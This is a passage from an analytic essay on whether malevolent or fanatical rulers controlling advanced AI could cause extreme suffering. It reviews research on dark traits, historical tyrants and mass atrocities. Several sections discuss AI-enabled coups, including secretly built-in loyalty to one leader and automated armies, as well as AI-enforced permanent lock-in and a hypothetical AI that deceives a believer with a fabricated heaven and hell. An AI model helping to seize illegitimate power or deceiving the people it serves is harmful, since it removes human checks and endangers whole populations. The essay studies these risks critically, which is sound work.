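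The correlation could also overstate how often the most extreme people reach power. Landay and Harms suggest that a moderate level of psychopathic tendencies may be best for a leader, because some boldness helps with hard decisions but recklessness and nastiness do not. Grijalva and colleagues likewise found that leaders with moderate narcissism were the most effective. If a trait helps people up to a point and then holds them back, the correlation can be positive while the most extreme people almost never reach the top. Severe psychopathy, particularly the impulsive and antisocial part, is associated with prison, psychiatric admissions and homelessness. Anderson and colleagues looked for a similar curve in disagreeableness and did not find one, but their samples would have included very few extreme people.

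Revolutions may select for different traits than companies or elections do. The political scientist Jeff Colgan argued in 2013 that revolutionary politics selects for ambitious, ruthless and risk-tolerant leaders. This is plausible, because cautious people seldom join conspiracies that they probably won't survive, and scrupulous people may lose to rivals who are willing to kill them. Nai and Maier similarly suggest that narcissism is most useful to politicians in turbulent times.

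People may also be more willing to support leaders with dark traits when they are afraid. *Leadership and the dark triad of personality* reports two surveys, of 58 and 87 people, and an experiment with 189, in which people who felt uncertain about themselves were more likely to support leaders with psychopathic traits. These are small studies of personal uncertainty, and a war or an economic collapse may affect people differently. But if upheaval has this effect, such leaders could gain support in a period when AI is rapidly changing the economy and the balance of power between countries.

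In an established autocracy, the balance that Anderson and colleagues found between intimidation and kindness could shift. An employee who bullies his colleagues loses their help. A dictator can have people arrested for refusing to help, so he may keep most of the benefits of intimidation with fewer of the drawbacks. He still needs some allies, because generals and bodyguards who hate him are dangerous. *What is malevolence?* suggests that some environments, such as the North Korean autocracy, may select so strongly for malevolence that its rate in the general population hardly matters.

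Some autocrats, such as Kim Jong-il, who succeeded his father, did not have to compete for power in the usual way. When power passes within a family, who rules may depend more on chance than on competition, although a cruel ruler's son may well have inherited genes that contributed to the cruelty and will have grown up in his father's household.

### Sadists and the people who control AI

The studies of managers described above measured psychopathy, narcissism or disagreeableness, not sadism, and only part of what they found could apply to sadists. Biographers have described some dictators as malignant narcissists, a label that includes sadism. These cases suggest that sadists sometimes reach the top, although it is difficult to judge the character of a dead tyrant. We can't tell from these cases how many sadists tried to gain power.

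Sadism may make it harder to gain power, since enjoying other people's pain does not help anyone write a good speech or win over a committee, and people who notice that someone is a sadist will probably avoid him. A patient and strategic sadist may hide it well enough that it doesn't hold him back, and his cruelty might be an asset in a secret police force or a civil war, where his superiors need someone willing to hurt people. The correlation between sadism and power could therefore be slightly negative in most of the world and strongly positive in a few places, and those places might produce most of the sadistic rulers.

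Even less is known about the people who control the development of AI. *What is malevolence?* lists as a question for future research the distribution of dark traits among AI developers and the leaders of influential organisations. The leaders of AI companies are few, busy and well aware of how a bad result would look, so an ordinary questionnaire would reveal little about them. Research on managers is probably the closest comparison, and it suggests at most a small advantage for people with dark traits. But founding a company and beating its rivals is a more extreme contest than getting promoted, and politicians or generals might eventually take control of advanced AI from the companies.

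Selection also changes the odds when several people share control. Suppose that ten people, whose characters are statistically independent, jointly control the most advanced AI. The chance that at least one of them is more than two standard deviations above average on a given dark trait is about 21% if the trait is uncorrelated with power, 40% if the correlation is 0.07 and 80% if it is 0.2. Such a person would still have to outmanoeuvre the other nine to do as he liked. If one person had sole control, the corresponding chances would be only 2.3%, 5% and 15%, but nobody else could stop him.

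## How far the personalities of tyrants explain mass atrocities

Premise 3 of the argument is that the character of whoever controls advanced AI would shape the outcome. Nobody has had that kind of control, so the closest evidence comes from rulers with almost unlimited power over a country. The usual examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who all seem to have been cruel and whose regimes killed tens of millions of people. That doesn't show that their cruelty is the reason so many people died.

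### What the three men did

Althaus and Baumann collect reports of personal cruelty by tyrants. After the 1944 attempt to assassinate Hitler, executioners followed his instructions to hang the plotters with piano wire and film their deaths. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, later said that Hitler "loved the film and had it shown over and over again". Mao reportedly enjoyed watching torture and imitated what the victims went through. Stalin ordered torture and repeatedly turned on friends and former comrades.

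In Meduza's interview *Bolshevik politics was warfare* (2023), the historian Ronald Suny describes the young Stalin as a street fighter and a manipulator who would do anything for the revolution and saw himself as inseparable from it. Stalin's personality cult also suggests narcissism. Tucker, who was in Moscow at the time, recalls that for over a year *Pravda* printed daily lists of organisations that had sent Stalin birthday greetings. But a cult also helps a dictator stay in power, so it does not prove narcissism.

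Psychiatrists call a combination of narcissism, antisocial behaviour, sadism and paranoia "malignant narcissism". *Why Tyrants Go Too Far* (Glad, 2002) uses this idea to explain why tyrants so often undermine themselves after winning power, based on a study of Stalin, Hitler, Saddam Hussein and several ancient tyrants. In her account, a narcissist with very little conscience has some advantages in the struggle for power, and other people keep his fantasies in check while he is still weak. Once he is secure, he loses touch with reality and starts to act on those fantasies, then becomes more erratic, fails more often and grows more paranoid. Glad found some truth in rival explanations, including cold political calculation, but thought this one fitted best.

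### Cruelty and policy

The film Hitler reportedly enjoyed involved a small number of victims. The Holocaust killed six million Jews, who suffered terribly, but the Nazis designed the extermination camps to kill people quickly and in great numbers. There is no evidence that Hitler ever visited one. He wanted the Jews gone from the world, which is a different aim from wanting them to suffer.

Historians disagree about what Stalin intended in the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, known as the Holodomor. Some consider it a deliberate attempt to destroy Ukraine. Suny blames Stalin for the famine but calls it "incompetence and brutality". He argues that the regime wanted Ukrainians alive and producing grain, but took so much of it, including the seed for the next harvest, that they starved. He adds that famine struck Russian areas along the Volga too, and that Kazakhstan lost a larger share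 of its people than Ukraine did.

The Great Purge of the late 1930s is harder to explain by policy. Stalin's secret police tortured hundreds of thousands of people until they confessed to treason, and then killed them. The torture served to produce confessions, but the regime had invented the crimes. Suny calls the purges irrational and says historians have no good answer to why Stalin began them. Paranoia or cruelty may be part of the answer.

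The famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to transform Chinese farming and industry, killed about 30 million people. It was his largest disaster and probably the one he least intended. Althaus and Baumann list it among the atrocities in which the three dictators were directly involved, but *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which Althaus co-wrote, leaves it out of its list of deliberate killings because the deaths seem to have resulted from delusional theories about agriculture. Mao's character could still have mattered, because officials are slow to report a famine to a vain ruler who punishes people for bringing bad news.

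### Problems with the evidence about character

No psychologist examined any of these men for a study of tyrants. *Stalin* (2005), a psychiatric journal's review of a biography, notes that details of tyrants' personal lives are often deliberately obscured. Intelligence services also profile living foreign rulers without adequate data or interviews, according to the Kirkus review *Tyrannical Minds*.

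The labels are also applied to very different people. A chapter in The Psychologist describes both Hitler and Hong Xiuquan, the self-proclaimed messiah who led the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, as malignant narcissists. According to Cambridge University Press's description, a book on narcissism in politics uses Hitler, Woodrow Wilson and Mohandas Gandhi as examples. If narcissism describes both Hitler and Gandhi, it cannot by itself predict who will commit an atrocity.

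Some of the most vivid stories come from doubtful sources. Speer had served Hitler for years, so he had good reason to distance himself from him after the war. The story of Mao's pleasure in torture comes from *Mao: The Unknown Story*, a hostile biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday. Many specialists on China have criticised it, including Andrew Nathan, who complained in a 2005 review that many of its discoveries rested on sources nobody could check. Khrushchev, who succeeded Stalin, accused him in a secret speech in 1956 of unjustly imprisoning and torturing thousands of loyal Communists, according to *A History of Western Society*. The accusation was true, but Khrushchev had helped to carry out the terror and stood to gain by blaming Stalin alone.

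Hindsight can bias even honest accounts of a leader's personality. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians and journalists may notice signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm and overlook the same signs in leaders who did good.

Choosing only the worst cases makes the link between malevolence and atrocity look stronger than it may be. Suppose we could be certain that Hitler, Stalin and Mao all had very strong dark traits. The strength of this evidence would still depend on what share of autocrats have such traits, which nobody knows. If only a fifth do, the chance that three picked at random would all have them is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the pattern would need explaining. But if 70% do, the chance is 34%, and the three cases are very weak evidence that these traits explain why these regimes killed more people than others.

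A better test would include malevolent rulers who killed relatively few people and decent rulers whose governments killed many. Duvalier of Haiti and Ceaușescu of Romania are on Althaus and Baumann's list of malevolent dictators, but they killed far fewer people than the other three. This may be mostly because they ruled smaller countries.

### Eight of the ten worst atrocities

Ideology is the main rival explanation. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800 and judges that fanaticism (absolute certainty, hatred of an enemy group and a willingness to use any means) was a major cause of eight. The two exceptions are the First World War, which it attributes mainly to competition between great powers, and King Leopold II's rule in the Congo, which it attributes mainly to greed.

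The ranking depends on several decisions about what to count:

- The list includes only deliberate mass killing. The essay counts the Holodomor, on the view that Stalin made the famine worse on purpose, but leaves out famines in British India that killed 25 to 30 million people.
- It divides the Second World War into three entries.
- For the Taiping Rebellion, the Dungan Revolt and the Congo, it includes deaths from disease and starvation, because nineteenth-century records rarely separate them from killings. Violence directly caused only about half the deaths in the first two.
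- It does not adjust for the size of the world's population. If it did, the Napoleonic Wars would probably enter the list and the eight would become seven.

None of these decisions changes the broad result much. The essay also classified all events with more than 500,000 deaths, and attributed 69% of the deaths to fanatical actors and 16% to non-fanatical ones. Totalitarian regimes accounted for 60%, and democracies for less than 3%. Excluding accidental deaths does not make the finding circular, because a regime can kill deliberately for land or money, as Leopold's did.

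The phrase "major driver" is the weaker part, because it rests on the authors' own judgement that fanaticism was among the handful of most important causes. They knew what they expected to find, and they see some fanaticism even in the two exceptions, as colonial racism and nationalism. The list also has the same selection problem as the three dictators, since it leaves out fanatical movements that never killed many people.

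*Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran, 2021) found statistical associations between all three factors and atrocities from 1800 to 2020, with a stronger association for religion than for ethnicity. In Eswaran's model, a group wants territory and hostility between "us" and "them" makes the group more willing to kill for it, and neither motive depends on anyone being sadistic.

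Ideology and personality are very hard to separate in the worst cases, because Hitler, Stalin and Mao were fanatics who also seem to have had strong dark traits. Each also reshaped the ideology he adopted. Althaus and Baumann think ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than individual personalities. They focus on personality partly because tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies or for political stability.

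War and instability could also explain some of the link between tyrants' personalities and mass atrocities. Hitler rose to power in Germany after a lost war and an economic collapse, and Stalin and Mao belonged to parties that had won civil wars. Such conditions help ruthless people gain power, and they make mass killing more likely whoever is in charge.

### The people who carried out the orders

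Stalin needed interrogators, guards, clerks and informers to torture hundreds of thousands of people, and most of these helpers can't have been sadists if sadism is at all rare.

The best-known evidence on obedience is Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment. An experimenter told 40 men to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a man in another room whenever he made a mistake. The participants did not know that the shocks were fake. Twenty-six of them continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts, although by then the man had stopped answering. Many were visibly distressed and surely wanted to stop. An hour in a laboratory is very different from years in a prison camp, but the experiment makes it easier to believe that a cruel ruler can find enough people to obey him.

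It still matters a great deal who rules if most people will obey either a cruel order or a kind one. But the ruler needs their obedience, and past tyrants had to keep their police and generals loyal, or at least frightened, to harm people on a large scale.

### What happens when a leader dies

Historians cannot observe how the 1930s would have gone without Stalin, but economists have found a partial way to test how much leaders matter. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Such deaths are not usually caused by a bad economy, so a lasting change in growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader.

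They compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after. If leaders made no difference, these changes would vary only as much as changes at other times. In fact, their variance was 31% larger. Let *J* be the ratio of the observed variance to the expected one (here 1.31), *σ* the standard deviation of annual growth (about 6 percentage points) and *T* the number of years in each period. If the quality of one leader is unrelated to that of the next, the effect of a leader who is one standard deviation better is

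*θ* = *σ*√((*J* − 1)/*T*),

or about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. For autocrats it was 2.1 points, and for democratic leaders the researchers found no detectable effect. Among autocrats, the effects were strongest where there were no political parties or no legislature. China is a striking case. Jones (2008), in *National Leadership and Economic Growth*, reports that growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% after his death.

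Easterly and Pennings dispute the contrast between autocrats and democrats. They estimated the effects of individual leaders on economic growth and found that leaders in non-democratic countries were no more likely than leaders in democracies to have a statistically significant effect. Both findings could be right if growth is more erratic in autocracies, since that would make it harder to distinguish a leader's influence from luck.

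A leader's effect on economic growth also may not carry over to atrocities. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars or civil wars after leaders died, although these are so rare that the study could easily have missed a change. But a ruler controls whom his police arrest much more directly than he controls economic growth, so if autocrats can affect growth, they can probably affect repression too.

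In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed, reasoning that luck often decides whether a bullet hits. Killing an autocrat made a move towards democracy more likely, at three times the usual rate according to Jones. Killing a democratic leader had no such effect.

### Stalin and his successors

The Soviet Union after 1953 is a more direct comparison, because the ruler changed but the official ideology did not. Stalin died on 5 March. By 27 March the press had published an amnesty, and within about three months the government had released some 1.5 million prisoners, around 60% of those in the Gulag, the Soviet labour camp system. Acton describes a general reduction in coercion and says the party regained control of the secret police. Khrushchev and later Gorbachev shared much of Stalin's ideology, as Althaus and Baumann point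 out, but did far less harm.

The timing of the amnesty suggests that Stalin himself had kept the camps full. But his successors were not especially gentle. Lavrenty Beria, who proposed the amnesty, had run Stalin's secret police, and according to Gulag History's *Dissidents*, Khrushchev had personally taken part in the terror. The amnesty also left most political prisoners in the camps.

Tikhonov shows in *The End of the Gulag* that officials in the ministry that ran the camps had wanted to empty them for years, because the camps cost more than they produced and turned petty thieves into professional criminals. A 1951 plan would have moved 1.8 million prisoners into exile to work for the ministry. The ministry rejected it, but the 1953 amnesty covered almost exactly the same mix of offences. Moral concern had little to do with either the plan or the amnesty. Adler describes how a bureaucracy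 used to repression blocked many of the new leaders' efforts at reform.

The new leaders also had less power than Stalin. None of them could safely order the others' deaths, and each had reason to fear a rival who controlled the secret police. They had Beria executed later that year, and he was the last major Soviet politician to die that way. The fall in repression may therefore owe as much to the division of power as to any difference in character.

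### Whether power changed them

If power itself makes people cruel, the tyrants' cruelty may result from their position. Stalin's early career gives this idea some support. Suny notes that Stalin was relatively moderate when he returned from exile in 1917, and more willing than Lenin to keep dissenters in the party. In the 1920s he backed a compromise that let peasants control their own farming. He still wanted party unity in the 1930s, but by then he controlled the police and could have dissenters shot.

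This also fits Glad's theory, in which power removes restraints from someone who was already dangerous. Suny sees signs of the later tyrant in the young Stalin, who was already manipulative, and Hitler had called for violence against his enemies in *Mein Kampf* years before he ruled Germany. A decent person with the same power would behave much better if Glad is right, but not if power corrupts almost everyone.

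Experiments show that power corrupts people to some extent, at least on a small scale. In one by Bendahan and colleagues (2015), which Althaus and Baumann cite, participants led groups and divided money between themselves and their followers. Those with more followers and more freedom to choose were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. Taking extra money is far less serious than torture, however, and the study of leaders' deaths found no sign that rulers get steadily worse, since how long a leader had been in office did not predict whether economic growth rose or fell after he died.

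Power probably changes people somewhat and also allows them to do what they already wanted. Nobody has measured how much each effect contributes to how dictators behave.

### What this means for premise 3

The historical record supports the claim that a ruler's decisions can change the lives of millions when nobody can stop him. It is weaker evidence that his dark traits are decisive, because their effects are hard to separate from those of ideology, war and holding power. There is very little evidence that sadism in particular caused the great atrocities. Most of the killers wanted land, obedience, revenge or the elimination of a hated group, and they either used suffering as a means to these ends or did not care about it.

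The smaller cruelties, such as Hitler's film, if Speer told the truth about it, may be the most relevant evidence for premise 3. They suggest that some people who reach absolute power enjoy others' suffering and will arrange it when they can. But each involved few victims compared with the famines and massacres, so predicting vast suffering from them requires assuming that a ruler who enjoys the deaths of a few enemies would want the same for millions.

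Death tolls are also a poor measure of the outcome that premise 3 describes. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that North Korea's regime has caused a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, far too few for the list of ten, although most of its 26 million people live in misery. A ruler who kept his victims alive to torment them might not appear on such a list either.

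## What a malevolent ruler could do with advanced AI

Past tyrants needed willing subordinates, could face revolt or foreign armies, eventually died, and could hold only so many victims. Advanced AI might remove each of these limits, though some look much easier to remove than others.

### Ruling without helpers

Even an absolute dictator needs a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out. He would stop needing them if AI that followed his commands could do the same work. For example, a dictator now has to keep thousands of officers content or afraid, because an officer ordered to fire on a crowd can refuse, warn the crowd or join a plot. He would no longer have to do this if he replaced them with armed drones that obeyed only him.

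Advanced AI could also help someone take power in the first place. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) call this an AI-enabled coup and describe three ways it could happen. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that the army later buys. Or a few people in a company or government could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for strategy, hacking and weapons design until nobody could stop them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a group outside the state might build an automated army from scratch.

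*Here Are The Pathways*, an essay on threats from AI, finds the idea of such coups convincing but says there is little empirical work on it because it is so new. The case rests mostly on reasoning about what soldiers and officials do today and what would happen if machines replaced them.

If AI made coups easier, malevolent people might lead a smaller share of the successful ones but a larger number of them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics and malevolent people are more likely to attempt a violent coup and probably better at it. But it also suggests that AI could make a coup possible through clever manipulation and very little bloodshed, which would attract plotters who could never order a massacre. Suppose that without AI there would be two successful coups in some period, one of them led by a malevolent person. If AI raised the total to ten and malevolent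 people led a fifth of them, there would be two malevolent rulers instead of one.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts instead that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Enemies of the regime can use AI agents to attack it cheaply from a distance. AI also lacks the loyalty, honour and willingness to sacrifice that strong states depend on, and regimes will be unable to align or punish it.

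The point about loyalty matters only if the regime fails to make its AI obedient, since an AI that reliably does what the ruler wants doesn't have to be honourable. If the regime does fail, the ruler is in an especially bad position, because he has dismissed the people who could have monitored the AI. Althaus and Baumann think malevolent people are more likely to ignore warning signs when they develop powerful AI, because dark traits are associated with risk-taking. So some attempts at malevolent rule would probably put a misaligned AI in power instead of a tyrant.

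### Revolts and foreign armies

Popular revolt has been a weak limit on the worst regimes. Peaceful protest has brought down many governments, but according to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, it has never overthrown the most totalitarian fanatical regimes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. AI surveillance and propaganda would therefore have done little to make Stalin safer from his own people. AI would do more for tyrants with a weaker hold on power. Ceaușescu fell in December 1989 after the Romanian army changed sides, which an obedient automated army would not have done.

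*Algorithmic A-Legality* predicts that AI will leave authoritarian regimes with growing numbers of redundant and angry citizens. They would endanger a ruler who still needed human soldiers, but they couldn't threaten him with a strike, because the economy would no longer depend on their work.

Foreign armies have been the more effective limit on malevolent rulers, and AI might remove it by giving one country an enormous lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes two groups whose economies follow the same growth curve, with one group further along it. The group ahead keeps the same proportional lead if both grow at the same constant rate, but its lead widens if growth keeps speeding up.

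For example, suppose a country's output is inversely proportional to the time left before some future date, and one country is a year ahead of its rival. When the leading country has ten years left and the rival has eleven, the leading country's economy is 10% larger. It is twice as large when the leading country has one year left, and 11 times as large when it has a tenth of a year left. No real economy could follow this curve to the end, but following it part of the way could turn a small head start into military dominance.

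Countries that fanatics already rule are very unlikely to lead in AI. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly governed by fanatical ideologies, and together they have about 0.5% of the world's economic output. Fanaticism can also hold back research. Nazi Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the regime rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", and a ruler who insists that his AI agree with him may fall behind rivals who want the truth from theirs. However, the Nazis still built the V-2 rocket, and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons, by exempting some scientists from ideological demands. A backward regime could also steal a leading AI model. It would be more dangerous if a malevolent person took over a country or company that is already ahead.

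A malevolent ruler might not need to conquer other countries. Other states already leave North Korea's regime in place, and the United States entered the Second World War only in late 1941, after Japan attacked it. Future weapons that favoured defence would protect a weak regime even better.

### Death and lock-in

However complete a tyrant's control has been, his successors have been free to undo what he did. The pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every Egyptian god except the Aten, the sun disc, and tried to erase the other gods' names. After his death, people gradually went back to the old religion and demolished many of his monuments. Stalin's camps began to empty within weeks of his death.

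Advanced technology might let a ruler avoid having successors. Extreme life extension or mind uploading could keep him in office indefinitely, if either turns out to be possible. Without them, he might still be able to have AI systems enforce his laws after he dies. Human executors drift from their instructions, quarrel and die, whereas an AI could in principle check every new version of itself against the original orders. However, nobody knows how to guarantee that its goals would stay the same over centuries of upgrades.

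A ruler who overcame all of these limits would lock in his regime. An obedient army would protect him from his people, a large lead or a strong defence would protect him from other states, and his AI would keep the regime going after his death. The regime could last a very long time even if it weren't perfectly secure. With a 2% chance of falling each year, it would last 50 years on average, and with a one-in-a-million chance, a million years.

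Malevolent and fanatical rulers also seem more likely than others to want lock-in. A fanatic is by definition sure he is right, so he lacks one reason other rulers may have to let later generations correct them. A sadist has reason to want lock-in because any successor might release his victims.

### Victims who cannot die

A torturer with human victims needs prisons, food and a steady supply of new victims, because torture kills people or leaves them unable to respond. A ruler who could run minds on computers would need none of these. He could copy a mind as easily as a file, restore it to an earlier state whenever it broke down, and run it faster than a human brain.

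Running minds on computers would greatly increase the amount of suffering a ruler could cause. The eight billion people alive today together have eight billion years of experience each year. If a computer ran minds at a thousand times human speed, eight million copies of one person would have as much experience in a year as all of humanity. A ruler with a large enough computing centre could therefore create more suffering than he could by torturing everyone alive.

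All this depends on whether digital minds can feel anything, which nobody knows. If they can't, the suffering a ruler could cause is limited by the number of people and animals he controls. If they can, the uncertainty could make things worse. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that other countries would be less willing to fight a war for victims who might not be conscious.

A ruler's own belief about whether digital minds can suffer would also matter. In the migraine experiment, sadists enjoyed the aggression more than other people did only if they thought the victim had really suffered. A sadist who thought digital minds felt nothing might therefore have no interest in tormenting them. One who wrongly believed that they suffered might be satisfied with tormenting them, which would hurt nobody.

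### Suffering that nobody watches

A ruler could watch only a small fraction of these billions of victims. Nearly all the stories about tyrants' cruelty involve an audience. Hitler reportedly had the film of the hangings shown repeatedly, and Mao reportedly enjoyed watching torture. If a sadist needs to watch, his time limits how many people he can torture. A ruler who spent eight hours a day watching for 50 years, with an hour for each victim, would see 146,000 people tortured. That would be a monstrous crime, but far smaller than the atrocities of the twentieth century and far too small to be an s-risk.

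But the stories are a biased sample. When a tyrant watches a film with his staff, one of them may describe it later, but nobody would know if he privately enjoyed the thought of a distant prison camp. The migraine experiment also suggests that what matters is believing that someone is suffering, which doesn't require seeing it. Psychologists do not seem to have tested whether sadists would pay for suffering they will never see.

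How much suffering a sadistic ruler would want to cause probably depends on which of the two kinds of sadist described earlier he is. One who wants only the pleasure has no use for more victims than he can enjoy, while one who wants the suffering itself wants it even when he isn't there to see it. Retributivists are more like the second kind, because someone who believes that sinners deserve to burn will think justice has been done even if he never sees it happen.

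Some religious writers have wanted people in heaven to see the damned suffer. Thomas Aquinas wrote that the blessed see this suffering perfectly, so that they may delight more in their own happiness. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a hypothetical AI that wants to please a fanatical believer whose holy books say that people in paradise can see the damned suffer. The AI builds him that paradise, and then builds a hell as well because he expects to see one. A hell seems unlikely to come about this way, because an AI willing to pass off its own creation as God's could just as easily show him actors or simulations that feel nothing, which would probably take fewer resources.

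### Whether the appetite has a limit

Most selfish wants have a limit. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that most people thinking only of themselves would be satisfied with a galaxy or two, while moral aims can use any amount of resources because there is always more good to do or more evil to punish. If sadism works like other pleasures, a sadistic ruler should reach a point where extra victims give no more pleasure. Chester found that sadists feel worse after the pleasure fades, which could mean that they keep returning for more. But such a person might look for a new victim each day without ever wanting a million at once.

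However, a limit helps only if it is low. A ruler who would be satisfied with one galaxy could still make everyone in it suffer. It also matters whether the limit is a number of victims or a share of the ruler's resources. If he loses interest after 5,000 victims, gaining more resources won't increase that number. But a ruler who always devotes one millionth of his resources to cruelty would have a billion victims once he had enough computing power to run a million billion minds. Studies with noise blasts and hot sauce can't distinguish these two cases, since they gave each participant only one victim at a time.

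A retributive fanatic is much more likely to want suffering on this scale. A quarter of the participants in the survey about hell said that at least 7% of humanity, or about 560 million people, deserves unbearable pain forever. A ruler who acted on this belief would have 112,000 times as many victims as a sadist who was content with 5,000. Even if such sadists were a thousand times as likely to gain complete power, the fanatics would still account for over 100 times as many expected victims. The sadist might invent new torments that a believer would think improper, but he may only want the pain to last as long as it entertains him, whereas the believer wants it to last forever.

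A fanatical regime might not run out of people to punish. During the French Revolution's Reign of Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution, people competed to prove their loyalty, and this kept producing new enemies. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests, while admitting that it sounds far-fetched, that this could continue after a movement had won total power. Some members might even make themselves suffer as purification. This seems less likely under a single secure ruler, since his followers' zeal would affect what happened only if he wanted it to.

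In the worst cases, a ruler is both a sadist and a fanatic. His ideology gives him a reason to hurt millions of people he will never meet, and because he enjoys cruelty, he is less likely to waver when he sees what he has ordered.

### Whether security would make a ruler kinder

Davidson's article for Forethought offers some hope about callous rulers, who would have less to gain from cruelty once they were secure and rich. Karnofsky was less hopeful in a 2023 podcast interview quoted in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*. He saw no reason to assume that a head of state with really bad values would turn nice after becoming "wealthy, or powerful, or transhuman, or mind uploaded".

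Karnofsky spoke before Davidson wrote, and the two views are compatible. Davidson's argument is about cruelty as a means to an end, while Karnofsky was talking about people who have bad values to begin with. A ruler who jails journalists only because they threaten him can stop once they are no longer a threat, but one who hates journalists has no reason to stop and no longer needs to worry about how other countries will react.

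History gives Davidson's argument little support. Stalin launched the Great Purge when he already controlled the police and the party, and Glad thought that tyrants generally became worse once they had won. But this doesn't refute the argument, because no dictator has ever been completely secure. Stalin could always imagine a plot among his generals, while a ruler with an automated army and perfect surveillance could confirm that there was none. If he were paranoid, though, he might not believe it and might suspect the machines instead.

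Wealth may not satisfy a ruler who wants to be above other people, because that requires others to be below him. A narcissist can have all the food, houses and years of life he wants and still be furious that someone laughed at him. In a discussion of ideological fanaticism, Althaus agreed that contests for status could become more common as scarcity declines.

Security and wealth also remove a ruler's practical reasons to treat people well. Today even a brutal government needs people healthy enough to work and soldiers willing to fight for it. A ruler who needed neither could let people starve because feeding them was a nuisance, even without wanting them to suffer.

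A ruler who didn't care about suffering might also cause a great deal of it for small gains. If the most efficient digital workers were in constant pain, he might use them. A commenter on *Two sources of human misalignment* makes a similar point about factory farming, which made meat cheaper but was morally much worse than earlier farming. Althaus replied that he too saw no strong reason to think technological progress makes people more moral.

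Davidson is probably right that many ruthless people would persecute fewer opponents once they had nothing to fear. That would reduce the danger from callous and Machiavellian rulers, who are likely to be the majority of malevolent rulers, but not from sadists.

### Whether such a ruler would change his mind

Some writers on the long-term future propose a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would think carefully about its values and what to do with the future before doing anything irreversible. Another proposal is to build AI that acts on what a person would want if he knew more, had thought longer and were more like the person he wished to be. If cruel wishes come from ignorance or confusion, either proposal might remove them.

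Althaus argues in *Two sources of human misalignment* that malevolence and fanaticism are unusually likely to survive reflection. A good argument may change the mind of someone who is greedy or has made a mistake in reasoning. But fanatics treat questioning their ideology as forbidden and doubt as evil. Malevolent people who approve of their own cruelty can also protect it from reflection.

Althaus says that some people with strong dark traits dislike their malevolent urges and would get rid of them if they could, while others endorse them and see empathy as weakness. He gives no figures for either group and asks how many people are in the first. The proportion matters a great deal because someone ashamed of enjoying cruelty might use advanced technology to remove the desire, while someone who despised his own moments of pity could use it to remove the pity.

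Without such technology, people with dark traits may find it hard to change. Althaus and Baumann report that these traits are fairly stable over life and partly genetic, and that malevolence has no established treatment. But this is evidence about personality, and a man can keep a cruel temperament while deciding not to act on it. The ruler most likely to torment people forever is one who is proud of his cruel temperament.

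Fanatics seem easier to change in theory, because their hatred usually depends on factual claims. If a ruler wants to torture members of a minority because he thinks they murder children, learning that they don't should remove his reason. Many fanatics do eventually reform. But *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that a fanatic may care more about having his beliefs vindicated than about whether they are true. Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister in 1995, apparently did so partly to make predictions in the Torah come true. Such a man may imagine a better version of himself as more devout and unyielding.

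The essay illustrates this with an imaginary theocrat who gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040, after overseeing the torture and execution of thousands. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that cared about his happiness might prefer to leave his beliefs alone and change the world to fit them.

How convincing this is depends on how the AI works out what he would want. If it considers only what he would want after learning every relevant fact, he might well drop the hatred, even if learning those facts would have been painful. If it also respects his wish never to question scripture, he probably wouldn't. Under a dictatorship, the dictator would choose between these methods, and he could instead tell the AI to do what he wants now.

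Many people who are not fanatics are reluctant to revise their beliefs. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites research in which about 20% of people in Western societies did not think their beliefs should depend on evidence. About 30% of Americans told the World Values Survey that they would side with their religion if it conflicted with science. Most of these people wish nobody any harm, so we can learn little about cruelty from these figures. But they suggest that a ruler might not want the truth even if an AI could give it to him.

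Carlsmith's doubt applies even to a ruler who reflects sincerely. He suspects that different people's values might not converge "on reflection". On this view, two people can know all the same facts, make no mistakes in reasoning and still want different things. Reflection might therefore make Stalin's values more consistent without making them any kinder.

Carlsmith's view allows that a cruel ruler might stop being cruel, since values can diverge in harmless directions too. After a few centuries of thought, for example, a sadist might care mostly about chess. Someone who believes in objective moral truths may think such a change is likely, because careful thinkers should tend to discover that torture is wrong. But a sadist could accept that torture is wrong and keep torturing, just as many people eat meat even though they believe they shouldn't.

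Reflection also helps only if it comes before the irreversible decision. A ruler who would repent after 200 years of thought could still order an eternal prison in his first year and tell his AI to ignore any later request to close it, including his own.

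## Whether an AI indifferent to human values would avoid causing extreme suffering

Premise 4, that an AI indifferent to human values would have no wish for anyone to suffer, is close to true by definition. The word "malevolence" can obscure the difference between indifference to suffering and a wish for it. *What is malevolence?* defines it as a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being or to fail to value it, so an indifferent AI would count as malevolent, just as a torturer would.

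### Suffering as a narrow target

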